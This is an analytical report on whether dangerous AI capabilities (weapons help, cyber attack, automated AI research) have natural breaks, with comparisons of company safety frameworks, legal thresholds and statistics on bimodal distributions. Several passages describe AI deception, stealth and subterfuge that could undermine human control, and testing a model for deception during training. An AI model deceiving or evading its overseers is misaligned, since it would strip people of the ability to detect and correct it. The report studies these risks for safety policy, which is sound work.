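# Natural thresholds or continuous distributions in dangerous AI capabilities

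## The question and the four places where a break could lie

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer commits itself to added safeguards if its models become able to do certain dangerous things. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Most of these frameworks set capability levels. A company may carry on as before until a model reaches a level, when it should first protect the model better against theft or restrict what users can get out of it. But models seem to improve gradually, which raises the question of whether anything in the capabilities themselves changes at that level, or whether they increase in much the same way on both sides of it.

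The companies have done little to answer this. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, remarked that they had published their levels with little explanation of how they chose them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, still found the levels ad hoc and thinly justified. A break in a dangerous capability would make a level easy to justify, provided the break came where the danger begins. Without a break, companies would have to justify the level some other way.

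### Dangerous capabilities and the tests for them

A model's capability is what it can do when people make a proper effort to elicit it, which may be much more than it usually does. Commercial models ordinarily refuse to help with weapons, but users can sometimes persuade a model to help, and anyone with a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can retrain it to comply. Testers therefore try to find out what a model could do if it didn't refuse.

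Three kinds of capability get most of the attention: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyber attack, and automated AI research. Few people have the expertise to make a biological or chemical weapon, and even fewer of them would want to, but a model that advised as well as an expert would make that expertise available to everyone with access to it. Karnofsky pictures a user with a college education, some time and money, and no specialist background. In cyber attack, a model that finds unknown software flaws, or runs a whole intrusion, might make a middling state's hackers as capable as those of the best intelligence services. Automated AI research has no particular victim, but Karnofsky worries that it could create a feedback loop. A leading company has perhaps a few hundred top researchers, and copies of a model that could do their work might amount to hundreds of thousands more,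 which would bring every other danger closer.

An evaluation tests whether a model has such a capability, and to what degree. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends building one backwards from the decision it will inform. In the paper's example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official worries about people who work at the plants. They can already program and already know the plant, so a model's skill at either adds little. But they lack a way to move between machines on the network without setting off alarms. The evaluation should therefore test whether the model can help them do this, and the dangerous level is where its code would probably get past standard security products.

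The tests are indirect, and fixing one problem with a test tends to create another. Suppose the tester hides a flaw in some code and asks the model to exploit it. If the code was in the training data, the model may simply remember the answer. If it was not, the model may find the answer online. If the tester cuts off the internet, the test becomes less realistic, because a real attacker would have access to it. Biology is harder to test, since the decisive experiment would have ordinary people try to make and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky suggests harmless stand-ins of similar difficulty, such as work with a pathogen that does not spread between humans. All of these tests produce a quantity, such as the share of tasks solved or the *uplift*, which is how much better people do with the model than with the other tools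 they have.

### From a score to a yes or no

The decision that follows is a choice between distinct options. The company releases the model or holds it back, and it has installed a safeguard or it has not. Gekker and colleagues write that the results feed a process "that requires clear-cut choices". A *capability threshold* turns a measured quantity into such a choice. It is a level of capability, written into a policy or law, at which the policy or law requires added safeguards. Karnofsky describes the general form of such rules as an if-then commitment, under which a developer that finds capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay if it does not.

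The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, gives two reasons to set a threshold in advance rather than judge each model as it comes. Safeguards against severe harms may take a long time to build, and decisions made without a prior standard tend to be improvised. The brief also explains why thresholds are usually set on capability. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger, while risk is what people care about but nobody can yet estimate it well. Capability lies between the two, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also recommends using it because it is easier to evaluate than risk. A capability threshold therefore stands in for a threshold on harm, and either can be sharp when the other is not.

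A *cut-off* is a line set in a rule, whether or not anything in the world changes there. A *natural break* is a point where the thing being measured changes abruptly or has a gap, regardless of any rule. Every capability threshold is a cut-off, and the dispute is whether any of them falls, or needs to fall, on a natural break.

### The argument in premises

The case against hard lines runs like this:

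1. A hard cut-off should mark a real difference between the models on either side of it.
2. A real difference requires a natural break.
3. Dangerous capabilities have no natural break.

It follows that no hard cut-off on a dangerous capability does what it should. The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the thresholds must reject a premise.

Even if dangerous capabilities do have a natural break, it does not follow that the thresholds are justified. The premises about real differences give a necessary condition for a good line, not a sufficient one, and a break could occur at a level where the model is still harmless. Anyone who believes in natural thresholds also has to show that the break comes where the danger begins.

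Some people do expect a break, where AI changes in kind. *Continuity Assumptions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes their picture as a cliff. In this view, systems before the cliff cannot reason generally and are too weak to kill anyone or help much with safety research, while systems after it can reason generally and are strong enough to do both. Gradualists, including the post's author, expect systems in between.

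Anthropic had planned to define each higher level of safeguards, together with the tests for it, as a package. It gave this up in 2025 because thresholds for different dangers do not arrive together. The record of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) refers to this when it says that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The remark does not support the gradualist view, because the thresholds could fail to line up even if each had a sharp break of its own.

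The claim that a real difference requires a break looks the weakest of the three. A model that solves 80 tasks out of 100 still differs from one that solves 20, even after other companies release models that solve 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The new models only remove the reason for drawing the line at 50 rather than 49.

People who design thresholds mostly don't rely on the opening premise, at least in the strong form the argument needs. Gekker and colleagues require that testers can measure a threshold conveniently, that reaching it makes the threat more likely, and that experts can agree on whether a model has passed it. Karnofsky's five criteria include a plausible threat, very high potential damage and a description clear enough to build tests around. Neither list includes a natural break. A break would help, since experts will agree more readily if no model is near the threshold. But a capability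 that rose smoothly, and increased the danger as it rose, could meet all of these criteria. Whether a threshold justified this way is still objectionably arbitrary is a separate problem, and an old one in law and philosophy.

### Four places to look

The claim that dangerous capabilities have a break could mean at least four different things, because the break could be in any of four curves or distributions.

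1. The spread of models. Rank the existing models by capability and see whether they bunch together or leave a stretch of the scale empty.
2. The growth of capability. Plot capability against what goes into training (computing power, data, research effort) or against the calendar, and look for a leap.
3. The rise of harm. Plot expected harm against capability. Anterola and colleagues compute expected harm as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success, and any of these might shoot up at some level of skill.
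4. The safeguards needed. Plot the protection that a given risk calls for, and look for the point at which cheap measures stop being enough and only something of another kind will do.

An invented example shows how little a break in one of these places implies a break in the others. Suppose a test scores models from 0 to 100, and the score rises steadily by ten points with every doubling of computing power. Companies have trained three small models and three large ones, but no medium ones, because nobody has seen a market for them. Attackers make 100 attempts a year, each success does $10 million of damage, and an attempt's chance of success is the model's score divided by 1,000. A filter on the model's answers costs $2 million a year and stops nine attempts in ten. The developer will accept at most $5 million of expected damage a year. If the filter can't keep damage that low, the only remedy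 is a sealed facility, which costs $200 million a year.

| Model's score | Expected damage a year, no safeguards | Damage left after the filter | Safeguard needed | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $20 million | $2 million | Filter | $2 million |
| 25 | $25 million | $2.5 million | Filter | $2 million |
| 30 | $30 million | $3 million | Filter | $2 million |
| 70 | $70 million | $7 million | Sealed facility | $200 million |
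| 75 | $75 million | $7.5 million | Sealed facility | $200 million |
| 80 | $80 million | $8 million | Sealed facility | $200 million |

The distribution of models has a gap between scores of 30 and 70. Capability itself grows without a break; the gap exists because of what companies happened to build, and one medium-sized model would start to fill it. Harm has no break either, since each point adds the same $1 million. The cost of safeguards does have a break, rising a hundredfold at a score of 50.

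Suppose instead that the attack depends on a single trick that every model from 75 up can perform and no model below 75 can. Expected damage is then zero at 70 and $75 million at 75, even though growth is still linear and the models at 70, 75 and 80 are evenly spaced. A rule-maker who had drawn the line through the conspicuous gap would be requiring a sealed facility for a model that can't hurt anyone.

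Jumps in growth may also not show up in the spread of scores across models. If one company's models jump from 10 to 40, a second's from 20 to 50 and a third's from 30 to 60, the six models' scores are evenly spaced at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60.

The leap in safeguards is only partly natural, because it depends on the state of the art and on how much risk somebody has decided to bear. If a filter stopped nineteen attempts in twenty, the leap would move from 50 to the top of the scale, and if a developer would accept only $2.5 million of remaining damage, it would drop to 25. Still, the kind of effort required does change in something like this way. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had put its current tier of safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, whereas RAND judges the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national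 security community. Nobody has shown that this change coincides with a change in the danger, and other safeguards come by degrees. For its two levels of weapons risk, Anthropic's policy recommends broadly similar measures to the industry, held to a higher standard at the upper level. Karnofsky would set thresholds with the cost of safeguards in mind. He argues that if a safeguard is cheap and quick, a developer can adopt it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, without an elaborate commitment.

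In practice, people do not keep these places apart. *Continuity Assumptions* makes this point about several variables, such as how general a system's reasoning is and how fast AI takes off. Someone could expect a jump in one and smooth change in another, but in the author's experience, people who assume a jump in one critical variable soon assume jumps in the rest. The post also calls intuitions about continuity one of the few main factors beneath all disagreements about AI safety. It offers no survey to support this. Its main example is Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known theorists whose views, it says, hardly converged between 2018 and 2021 despite years of discussion. A commenter doubted that they had debated the speed of AI's takeoff at all in that period. The claim about all disagreements may be too broad, but the habit is still a real hazard, because people can easily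 mistake evidence of a jump on a benchmark for evidence of a jump in harm.

### Discontinuous, or only very steep

A true discontinuity is a point at which a quantity jumps from one value to another without taking the values between. The standard example is the Heaviside step function, which is 0 up to a point and 1 after it. By contrast, the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − c))) is continuous however large k is. Here x is the score, c is the midpoint of the climb and k is its steepness. The curve rises from 10% to 90% of its height over a width of about 4.4/k, or about 4.4 points on the invented scale when k = 1. Models five points apart could fall on either side of that climb with none on it, and a reader could not then distinguish the curve from a step by plotting their results.

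The difference between a steep climb and a jump hardly matters to someone who only wants to know where to set a threshold, because any cut-off within a steep climb will sort almost all models the same way.

Whether a dangerous capability develops continuously or in a jump affects how much warning developers get. If it develops continuously, there are possible systems with only part of the capability, and a developer may catch one. *Continuity Assumptions* describes a hypothetical company that keeps testing a large model for deception while it trains. The model does not go from hopeless at deceiving to fatally good at it in a single training step, so the testers can see its ability start to rise faster and stop the training. If the ability did jump, the testers would see no sign of it until afterward.

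But this benefit depends on how fast the change is. A commenter on the post asked how continuity would help if a new training method took a model from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. The author replied that developers with sensible oversight could still notice and halt. The commenter thought that even a year or two would be too short to solve the hard safety problems, and that competition would rule out a pause. As another commenter said, continuous and discontinuous change become equivalent in practice once the change is too fast for you to respond.

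A rule-maker therefore needs to compare the width of the steep stretch with the distance between tests. Anthropic's 2024 revision called for a full assessment at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods), or once six months of improvements made after training had accumulated. A climb spread over a hundredfold increase would include at least three assessments. A climb that took only a doubling could fall between two assessments, in which case the policy could respond no better than it could to a sudden jump.

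Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. It counts a drastic enough acceleration relative to those inputs as a jump, whatever its mathematical form. It does not assume smooth progress over calendar time, because AI systems that do research could increase research effort so fast that capabilities rise abruptly, even if they still rise smoothly relative to inputs. The paper treats sudden gains as tolerable if they are not too large, too frequent or too general, and calls for a wider safety margin the less predictable they are. Anthropic once used a sixfold buffer but dropped the figure in 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine the right one.

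## How safety frameworks define capability levels

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic define dangerous capability levels by describing something a model could do, or could help someone do, rather than by setting a test score. Their staff then decide which test results count as evidence of that capability. The wording of these descriptions is the best guide to what each company thinks changes at a given level.

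### The levels in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack, and AI self-improvement. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI had not worked out what the Critical safeguards should be when it wrote the framework, so it promised to halt development of any model at that level until it had. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it is doing so because most of the text dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems the company is building. No replacement had appeared by early December 2026.

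Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version of a policy launched in 2024, defines two kinds of capability level. A model at a Critical Capability Level may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it has no safeguards. On 17 April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, at which the harm could be significant but not severe. A model at a Critical level needs a safety case, a written argument that its risks are acceptably low. A model at a Tracked level needs only an ordinary assessment of the remaining risk.

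Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below its Critical levels. A model that passes one might reach the Critical level before Google's next full assessment, so the company investigates how close the model is and plans a response. If the model is still far from the level, Google may move the alert threshold. It may also test more often if progress speeds up. Because testing is periodic, a model that improves fast enough would pass both the alert threshold and the Critical level between two assessments.

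Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still listed as current on 2 December. The thresholds are part of its recommendations for the whole industry, under which a developer should give a strong argument at each threshold that the risk is low. Earlier versions listed specific controls instead. Anthropic has separate plans for itself and does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers do not, because it argues that if careful developers paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

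The table compares the definitions. Quotation marks pick out words that assessors have to interpret before they can classify a model.

| Domain | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, lower level | High: gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats | Tracked: helps people with few or moderate resources, creating a "material" risk of attacks with "significant" harm. Critical: helps the same people, adding expected harm at "severe" scale | "Significantly" helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons with "serious" potential for catastrophe |
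| Biological and chemical weapons, upper level | Critical: lets an expert develop a "highly dangerous" new threat, or carries out the whole engineering or synthesis of one unaided | None | Can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons |
| Cyber attack, lower level | High: removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for example by automating them against "reasonably" hardened targets | Critical: gives "sufficient" help with "high impact" attacks to add expected harm at "severe" scale | None |
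| Cyber attack, upper level | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many" "hardened" critical systems unaided, or devises and runs "novel" attacks from a general goal | None | None |
| AI research, lower level | High: equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant" mid-career engineer as assistant | Critical: its use has made AI progress "substantially" faster than in the past | Progress has doubled in pace, or soon will, and automation is plausibly a "substantial" cause |
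| AI research, upper level | Critical: is a "superhuman" research scientist, or delivers a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Critical: can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at "comparable" cost | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost |
| Misalignment | Under study, no level | Tracked: has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out a "significant" loss of human control | Is "highly" relied on, with "extensive" access and "moderate" capacity for subterfuge |
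| Manipulation | None | Critical, exploratory: "substantially" changes beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts | None |

Anthropic's two entries for AI research are alternative ways of meeting one threshold.

OpenAI's definition of Critical does not specify how many systems count as "many" or what counts as human intervention. It is therefore unclear whether a model would meet the definition if, left to find flaws unknown to the software's makers, it broke into 6 of 20 well-defended systems but an engineer had to restart it twice. In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. The announcement, *Path to Astra*, paraphrases the requirement of no human intervention as working "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy.

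Terms like "meaningful" also need a baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021, Google against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, against the best AI models of 2023. These baselines are all fixed, which matters because a moving baseline could keep every model below the threshold. If novices complete a step 5% of the time with 2021 tools, and each generation of models adds five percentage points, they will complete it 30% of the time after five generations, though no model will have improved on its predecessor by more than five points. Google considers what other companies' public models can do only after it has set a model's level, when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

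### What each definition assumes about a break

Some definitions assume a barrier. OpenAI's High level for cyber attack describes a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns "scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to making them. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars, a skill that perhaps hundreds of people in the world have, and a weapon at least as damaging as COVID-19.

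This wording implies that an attack needs several things at once, such as skill, money, materials and time, and that the scarcest of them limits how many attacks succeed. While skill is the scarcest, better models lead to more successful attacks. Once skill is plentiful, something else becomes the limit, and further improvement in the model matters less. If this is right, harm rises steeply over some range of capability and then levels off, even if capability grows smoothly throughout. But the word "bottleneck" does not specify how steep the rise is, since a model that can do half of a specialist's work reduces the shortage of skill without ending it.

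Google's general definition instead treats a capability level as a necessary condition for severe harm. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths to such harm and sets its Critical levels at the "minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause it. A model that lacks any of these capabilities can't cause the harm along that path, but a model that has them all won't necessarily cause it. Accordingly, Google considers the risk from a model below every level acceptable, and it applies safeguards to a model at a level and examines it more closely.

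A minimal set of capabilities necessary for harm would give a sharp threshold if each capability were either present or absent. If capabilities come in degrees, someone still has to decide how much of each is needed. There may also be more than one minimal set, because there is more than one way to cause harm. One attacker might need a model that plans well and another a model that troubleshoots laboratory work, in which case no single point on one scale separates the dangerous models from the rest.

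Google's individual levels do not list such sets. A model reaches the cyber level when it provides "sufficient uplift" to add expected harm at severe scale. This definition does not assume a sudden jump, since uplift can grow by any small amount and expected harm can grow with it. The level therefore depends on what counts as "severe", for which Google gives no figure. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

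Many levels compare a model with people, such as a novice, a mid-career engineer or a research team. These are landmarks on a continuous scale, much as two metres is a sensible depth to mark on a flood gauge because it is over most people's heads. Harm may jump at such a landmark, since an attacker whose model can replace a specialist no longer has to recruit one. The model's skill may still rise gradually past that point, because specialists differ in ability and a model can match the weaker ones first. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, would also limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

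For AI research, the companies look for a change in the pace of progress. Anthropic wants its threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. This is the closest any of the three frameworks comes to naming a natural break, but it is hard to tell when the onset has occurred. Anthropic chose a doubling of the rate of progress, and illustrates it with a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

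A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it is a superhuman researcher or if it speeds up progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months. Google requires a "substantial" acceleration. A company whose progress had tripled in speed could be past Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. This difference hardly matters if self-improvement takes off abruptly, because progress will pass both thresholds in quick succession, but if it builds gradually, the two could be reached years apart.

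Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February 2026 and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In April it clarified that AI capabilities must improve twice as fast, not that researchers must become twice as productive. In July it excluded cases where AI's help only keeps progress from slowing. The threshold is open to dispute even with access to the company's own data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by an independent evaluator, judged it plausible that models of July 2026 had already crossed an early warning threshold.

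Some of these thresholds depend partly on how a model is used. A model reaches Google's lower research level only if people have used it to accelerate AI development, so the same model could reach that level at a company that had reorganized its research around it but not elsewhere. Anthropic heads its list "Capability or usage threshold". Its misalignment threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets, so a company could cross it by giving an old model more access.

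Other thresholds depend on what a company can no longer rule out. Google's Tracked level for stealth begins where Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. OpenAI describes a similar practice in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with the law. It has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they were. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule this out for Astra. In September, it decided that the model did meet the level.

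A developer can argue that a model below a threshold of this kind is too weak to do the harm. Once the model crosses the threshold, the developer needs a different kind of argument, about filters, monitoring or the model's inclinations, even if the model has become only slightly more capable. The point at which the argument has to change depends on the tests as well as the model, so a better test could suddenly move it.

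None of the three companies claims that its levels mark natural breaks in capability. OpenAI's general definition of Critical is a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. This suggests a difference in kind between threats, but a model could approach the ability to create such a threat gradually.

OpenAI's criteria for choosing its three areas do not require a break either. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The first three criteria overlap with Karnofsky's criteria for tripwires, the capabilities that would trigger an if-then commitment. He adds two practical criteria, that the capability might need safeguards that are hard to put in place and that it might arrive fairly soon.

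### How the number of levels has changed

OpenAI's first framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The 2025 version kept only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on LessWrong, gives a case for dropping Low and Medium. Every model is at least Low, everybody agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models, and by 2025 any decent model was at least Medium, so neither label affected a decision. The post still favors keeping them, because they helped people think about danger on a scale from 0.0 to 4.0. On that view, the levels are points on a continuous scale, and it is useful to mark some below the one that requires action.

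OpenAI has since reintroduced a lower level in the legal document, which uses three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. In the first two areas, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat much of the wording of High and Critical, while Tier 1 covers models that offer little beyond what is publicly available. Presumably the lower tier is there because the document is meant to describe the risks of every covered model, including weak ones.

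In April 2026, Google added a second tier, called Tracked levels, to catch risks that might appear at lower capability than its Critical levels. The new tier covers weapons and misalignment but not cyber attack or manipulation, and Google says it may add more Tracked levels as its analysis of threats develops. Google did not indicate that it had found a new division among models.

Anthropic's history is the most complicated. In 2023 its AI Safety Levels were both categories of model and sets of safeguards, and, as Williams and Freund recount, the company promised to pause if it could not put the next set of safeguards in place in time. In 2024 it separated the two, so that reaching a capability threshold could require a particular safeguard without moving the whole model up a category. It also downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep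 itself running, to a checkpoint that prompts further testing. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted to "establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". After developing that sense, it concluded that the ability, at the level first chosen, did not require stricter safeguards.

In 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically accelerating AI research. It also added a weapons threshold for models that could help state programs with moderate resources. The current policy has a single research threshold again. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said it had found preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had passed them. A gradual rise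 in capability past a loosely worded threshold would produce this uncertainty, but poor tests would produce it even if the threshold were sharp.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and its successors have no cyber threshold. Neither Anthropic's record of changes nor the post that introduced version 3.0 explains why. One possible reason is that Anthropic reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and deals with other dangers elsewhere. Google has a cyber level but recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, reasoning that automated defenses and social adaptation would reduce the damage from a stolen model. OpenAI has two cyber levels and would halt development at the upper one if it lacked safeguards. These differences reflect views about how much harm cyber attacks can do, and a company could hold any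 of these views whether or not cyber skill itself has a natural threshold.

### Lines set by law

Legislators have preferred numerical thresholds based on training compute. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's legislature chose the same figure when it passed the RAISE Act that year.

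A developer can work out this number before training begins. A common approximation multiplies six by the number of parameters in the model (its weights) and by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Anyone who uses this formula with the same figures will get the same result. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and well below the Californian one.

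The number of operations used to train a model doesn't measure how dangerous it is. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which further weakens the link between training compute and capability. The count is also the same whether the training data were novels or genetic sequences. The European law partly accounts for these problems. Its threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest, and the European Commission can designate models that fall below it.

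SB 53 also sets a threshold for harm, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI applies these figures in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, though it mentions deaths but not serious injuries. Its Preparedness Framework keeps a much higher threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and gives the statutory figures in a separate compliance document.

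The harm figures are less exact than they look. Deaths can be counted after an incident, but the act concerns risks, so somebody has to judge beforehand whether 50 deaths are foreseeable. Legislators also had to choose the number, since harm does not change in kind between 50 victims and 100. New York's RAISE Act set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries when the legislature passed it in June 2025, before later amendments brought it closer to California's law.

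## Peaks, mixtures and gaps in a set of models

A natural break in the spread of models would divide them into two clumps. Someone who expects this might say that capability is bimodal, that there are two kinds of model, or that there is a gap between weak and strong models. These are different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't settle the others.

A *mode* is a peak in a distribution, a value more common than those just above and below it. A distribution with two modes is *bimodal*. A *mixture* is a distribution that pools two or more distinct groups, and it is defined by where its members came from, whatever its shape. A *gap* is a range of the scale that contains no models.

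If models lie on both sides of a gap, the distribution must fall to zero and rise again, so it has at least two peaks. This is the only safe inference between peaks, mixtures and gaps. A gap does not always separate two distinct kinds of model, as in the earlier example, where nobody had built a medium-sized one.

### Two groups with one peak

In 1975 Brian Joiner, a statistician at Penn State, published a photograph of his students lined up by height. It shows two clear humps, and textbooks later used the heights of men and women as the standard example of a bimodal distribution. In *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (2002), Schilling, Watkins and Watkins checked the example against a national survey of Americans in their twenties. The men averaged 69.3 inches and the women 64.1. The standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, was 2.92 inches for men and 2.75 for women. If each group's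 heights follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with these figures, pooling equal numbers of men and women gives a single broad hump.

The explanation is a theorem from 1904. If two normal groups have the same size and standard deviation, the pooled distribution has two peaks only when their averages differ by more than two standard deviations. The proof uses the shape of the bell curve, which bends downward like a dome within one standard deviation of its average and upward like a bowl beyond that. If the averages are more than two standard deviations apart, the point midway between them is more than one standard deviation from each, so both curves bend upward there and their sum has a dip. If the averages are closer than that, both curves bend downward at the midpoint and their sum has a peak there. This must be the only peak, because a mixture of two normal curves never has more than two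 peaks and this one is symmetrical.

Given the slightly unequal spreads of men's and women's heights, Schilling and colleagues put the difference in averages needed for two peaks at about 6.1 inches, compared with an actual difference of 5.2. Just past the threshold, the dip between the peaks is shallow. Two equal groups 2.2 standard deviations apart produce a dip of less than 3%, and a dip of 36%, as in Joiner's photograph, requires a separation of about three standard deviations. Groups of unequal size usually have to be further apart. If one group makes up only 30% of the total, the averages must differ by about 2.7 standard deviations, so a handful of dangerous models could easily be hidden in the shoulder of a larger harmless group's distribution.

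The result also depends on the exact shape of each group. Schilling and colleagues calculate that if very tall and very short people were somewhat more common than under a normal curve, a difference of 4.9 inches would be enough to produce two peaks, and height would be barely bimodal. The survey data fit the normal curve better, however. *Conditions for Bimodality and Multimodality of a Mixture of Two Unimodal Densities* (Došlá, 2009) derives the conditions for several other shapes. A small change in the tails can therefore add or remove a peak without making the two sexes any more or less distinct.

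The same could happen with models. Suppose half of a set had been trained on laboratory work and scored 60 on average, while the other half had not and scored 50, with a standard deviation of 6 in each half. The averages differ by 10 points, less than the 12 needed for two peaks, so a plot of all the scores would have only one. A single peak is therefore weak evidence against there being two kinds of model.

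### One group with two peaks

Even among Joiner's own students, the average heights of men and women were too close together to predict the two humps in his photograph. Part of the explanation is probably that people misreport their height. In another class, at the University of California at Davis, far too many men gave their height as exactly six feet. Chance also plays a part. A 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height also has two humps, although all of the students were men and were measured in their stocking feet.

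Two peaks can also appear in a single group without error or chance, because of the scale. Suppose that each model has a *latent ability*, an unobserved quantity that we estimate from its pattern of successes and failures. Call it θ, and suppose it follows a normal curve across models, with mean 0 and variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation). The test consists of equally hard tasks, and a model's score s is its chance of solving one:

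s = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

This is the logistic transform. A model with θ = 0 solves half of the tasks, and each further unit of ability multiplies its odds of success by about 2.7. Going from θ = 0 to θ = 1 adds 23 percentage points to the score, but going from θ = 4 to θ = 5 adds only about one. Strong models' scores therefore bunch together near 100%, and weak models' scores near 0%.

Whether this produces peaks depends on how many models are out there to squeeze. The score rises with ability at the rate s(1 − s), so the density of scores is the density of abilities divided by s(1 − s). Taking logarithms gives

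log f(s) = constant − θ²/(2σ²) − log s − log(1 − s).

Differentiate this with respect to θ and set the result to zero. Peaks and dips can occur only where

2s − 1 = θ/σ², which is the same as tanh(θ/2) = θ/σ².

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope 1/σ². The left-hand side is an S-shaped curve that passes through zero with slope 1/2 and then flattens out. The two always meet at θ = 0, where the score is 50%. If σ² is 2 or less, the line is at least as steep as the curve at that point and they meet nowhere else, so the scores have one peak, at 50%. If σ² is greater than 2, the line is less steep than the curve at that point and crosses it once more on each side, so the scores have a dip at 50% and a peak on either side. Vila, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Unit-log-symmetric models*, prove the same result in a study of distributions confined between 0 and 1.

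With a standard deviation of 2 (a variance of 4), the peaks lie near 2% and 98%, where the density is about 1.9 times that at 50%. This spread of ability is not extreme, since about two-thirds of the models score between 12% and 88%. The table gives the share of models in each score band, to the nearest percent.

| Standard deviation of ability | Score 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
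|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 26% | 31% | 26% | 8% |
| 2 | 24% | 18% | 16% | 18% | 24% |
| 3 | 32% | 12% | 11% | 12% | 32% |

In every row, the distribution of ability has a single peak at the average and falls off smoothly on both sides. But someone who saw only the bottom row would probably conclude that most models either can do the task or cannot.

The two peaks are real. A chance of success is a meaningful quantity, and the models at the two ends fail or succeed at these tasks almost every time. But the division depends on the tasks as much as on the models. If we give the models with a standard deviation of 2 harder tasks, so that the middle model succeeds 12% of the time rather than 50%, the distribution of scores has only one peak, close to zero. A rule-maker who had set a threshold at the earlier dip would find no dip in the new results.

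The critical variance of 2 also applies only to the normal curve. If ability follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1, which looks much like a normal curve and has a variance of about 3.3, the scores are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If ability follows a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails, Vila and colleagues show that scores pile up at 0% and 100% however narrow the spread of ability. If the tasks vary in difficulty, as they do on most tests, the overall score rises more gradually with ability, so two peaks appear only when the models' abilities are more widely spread.

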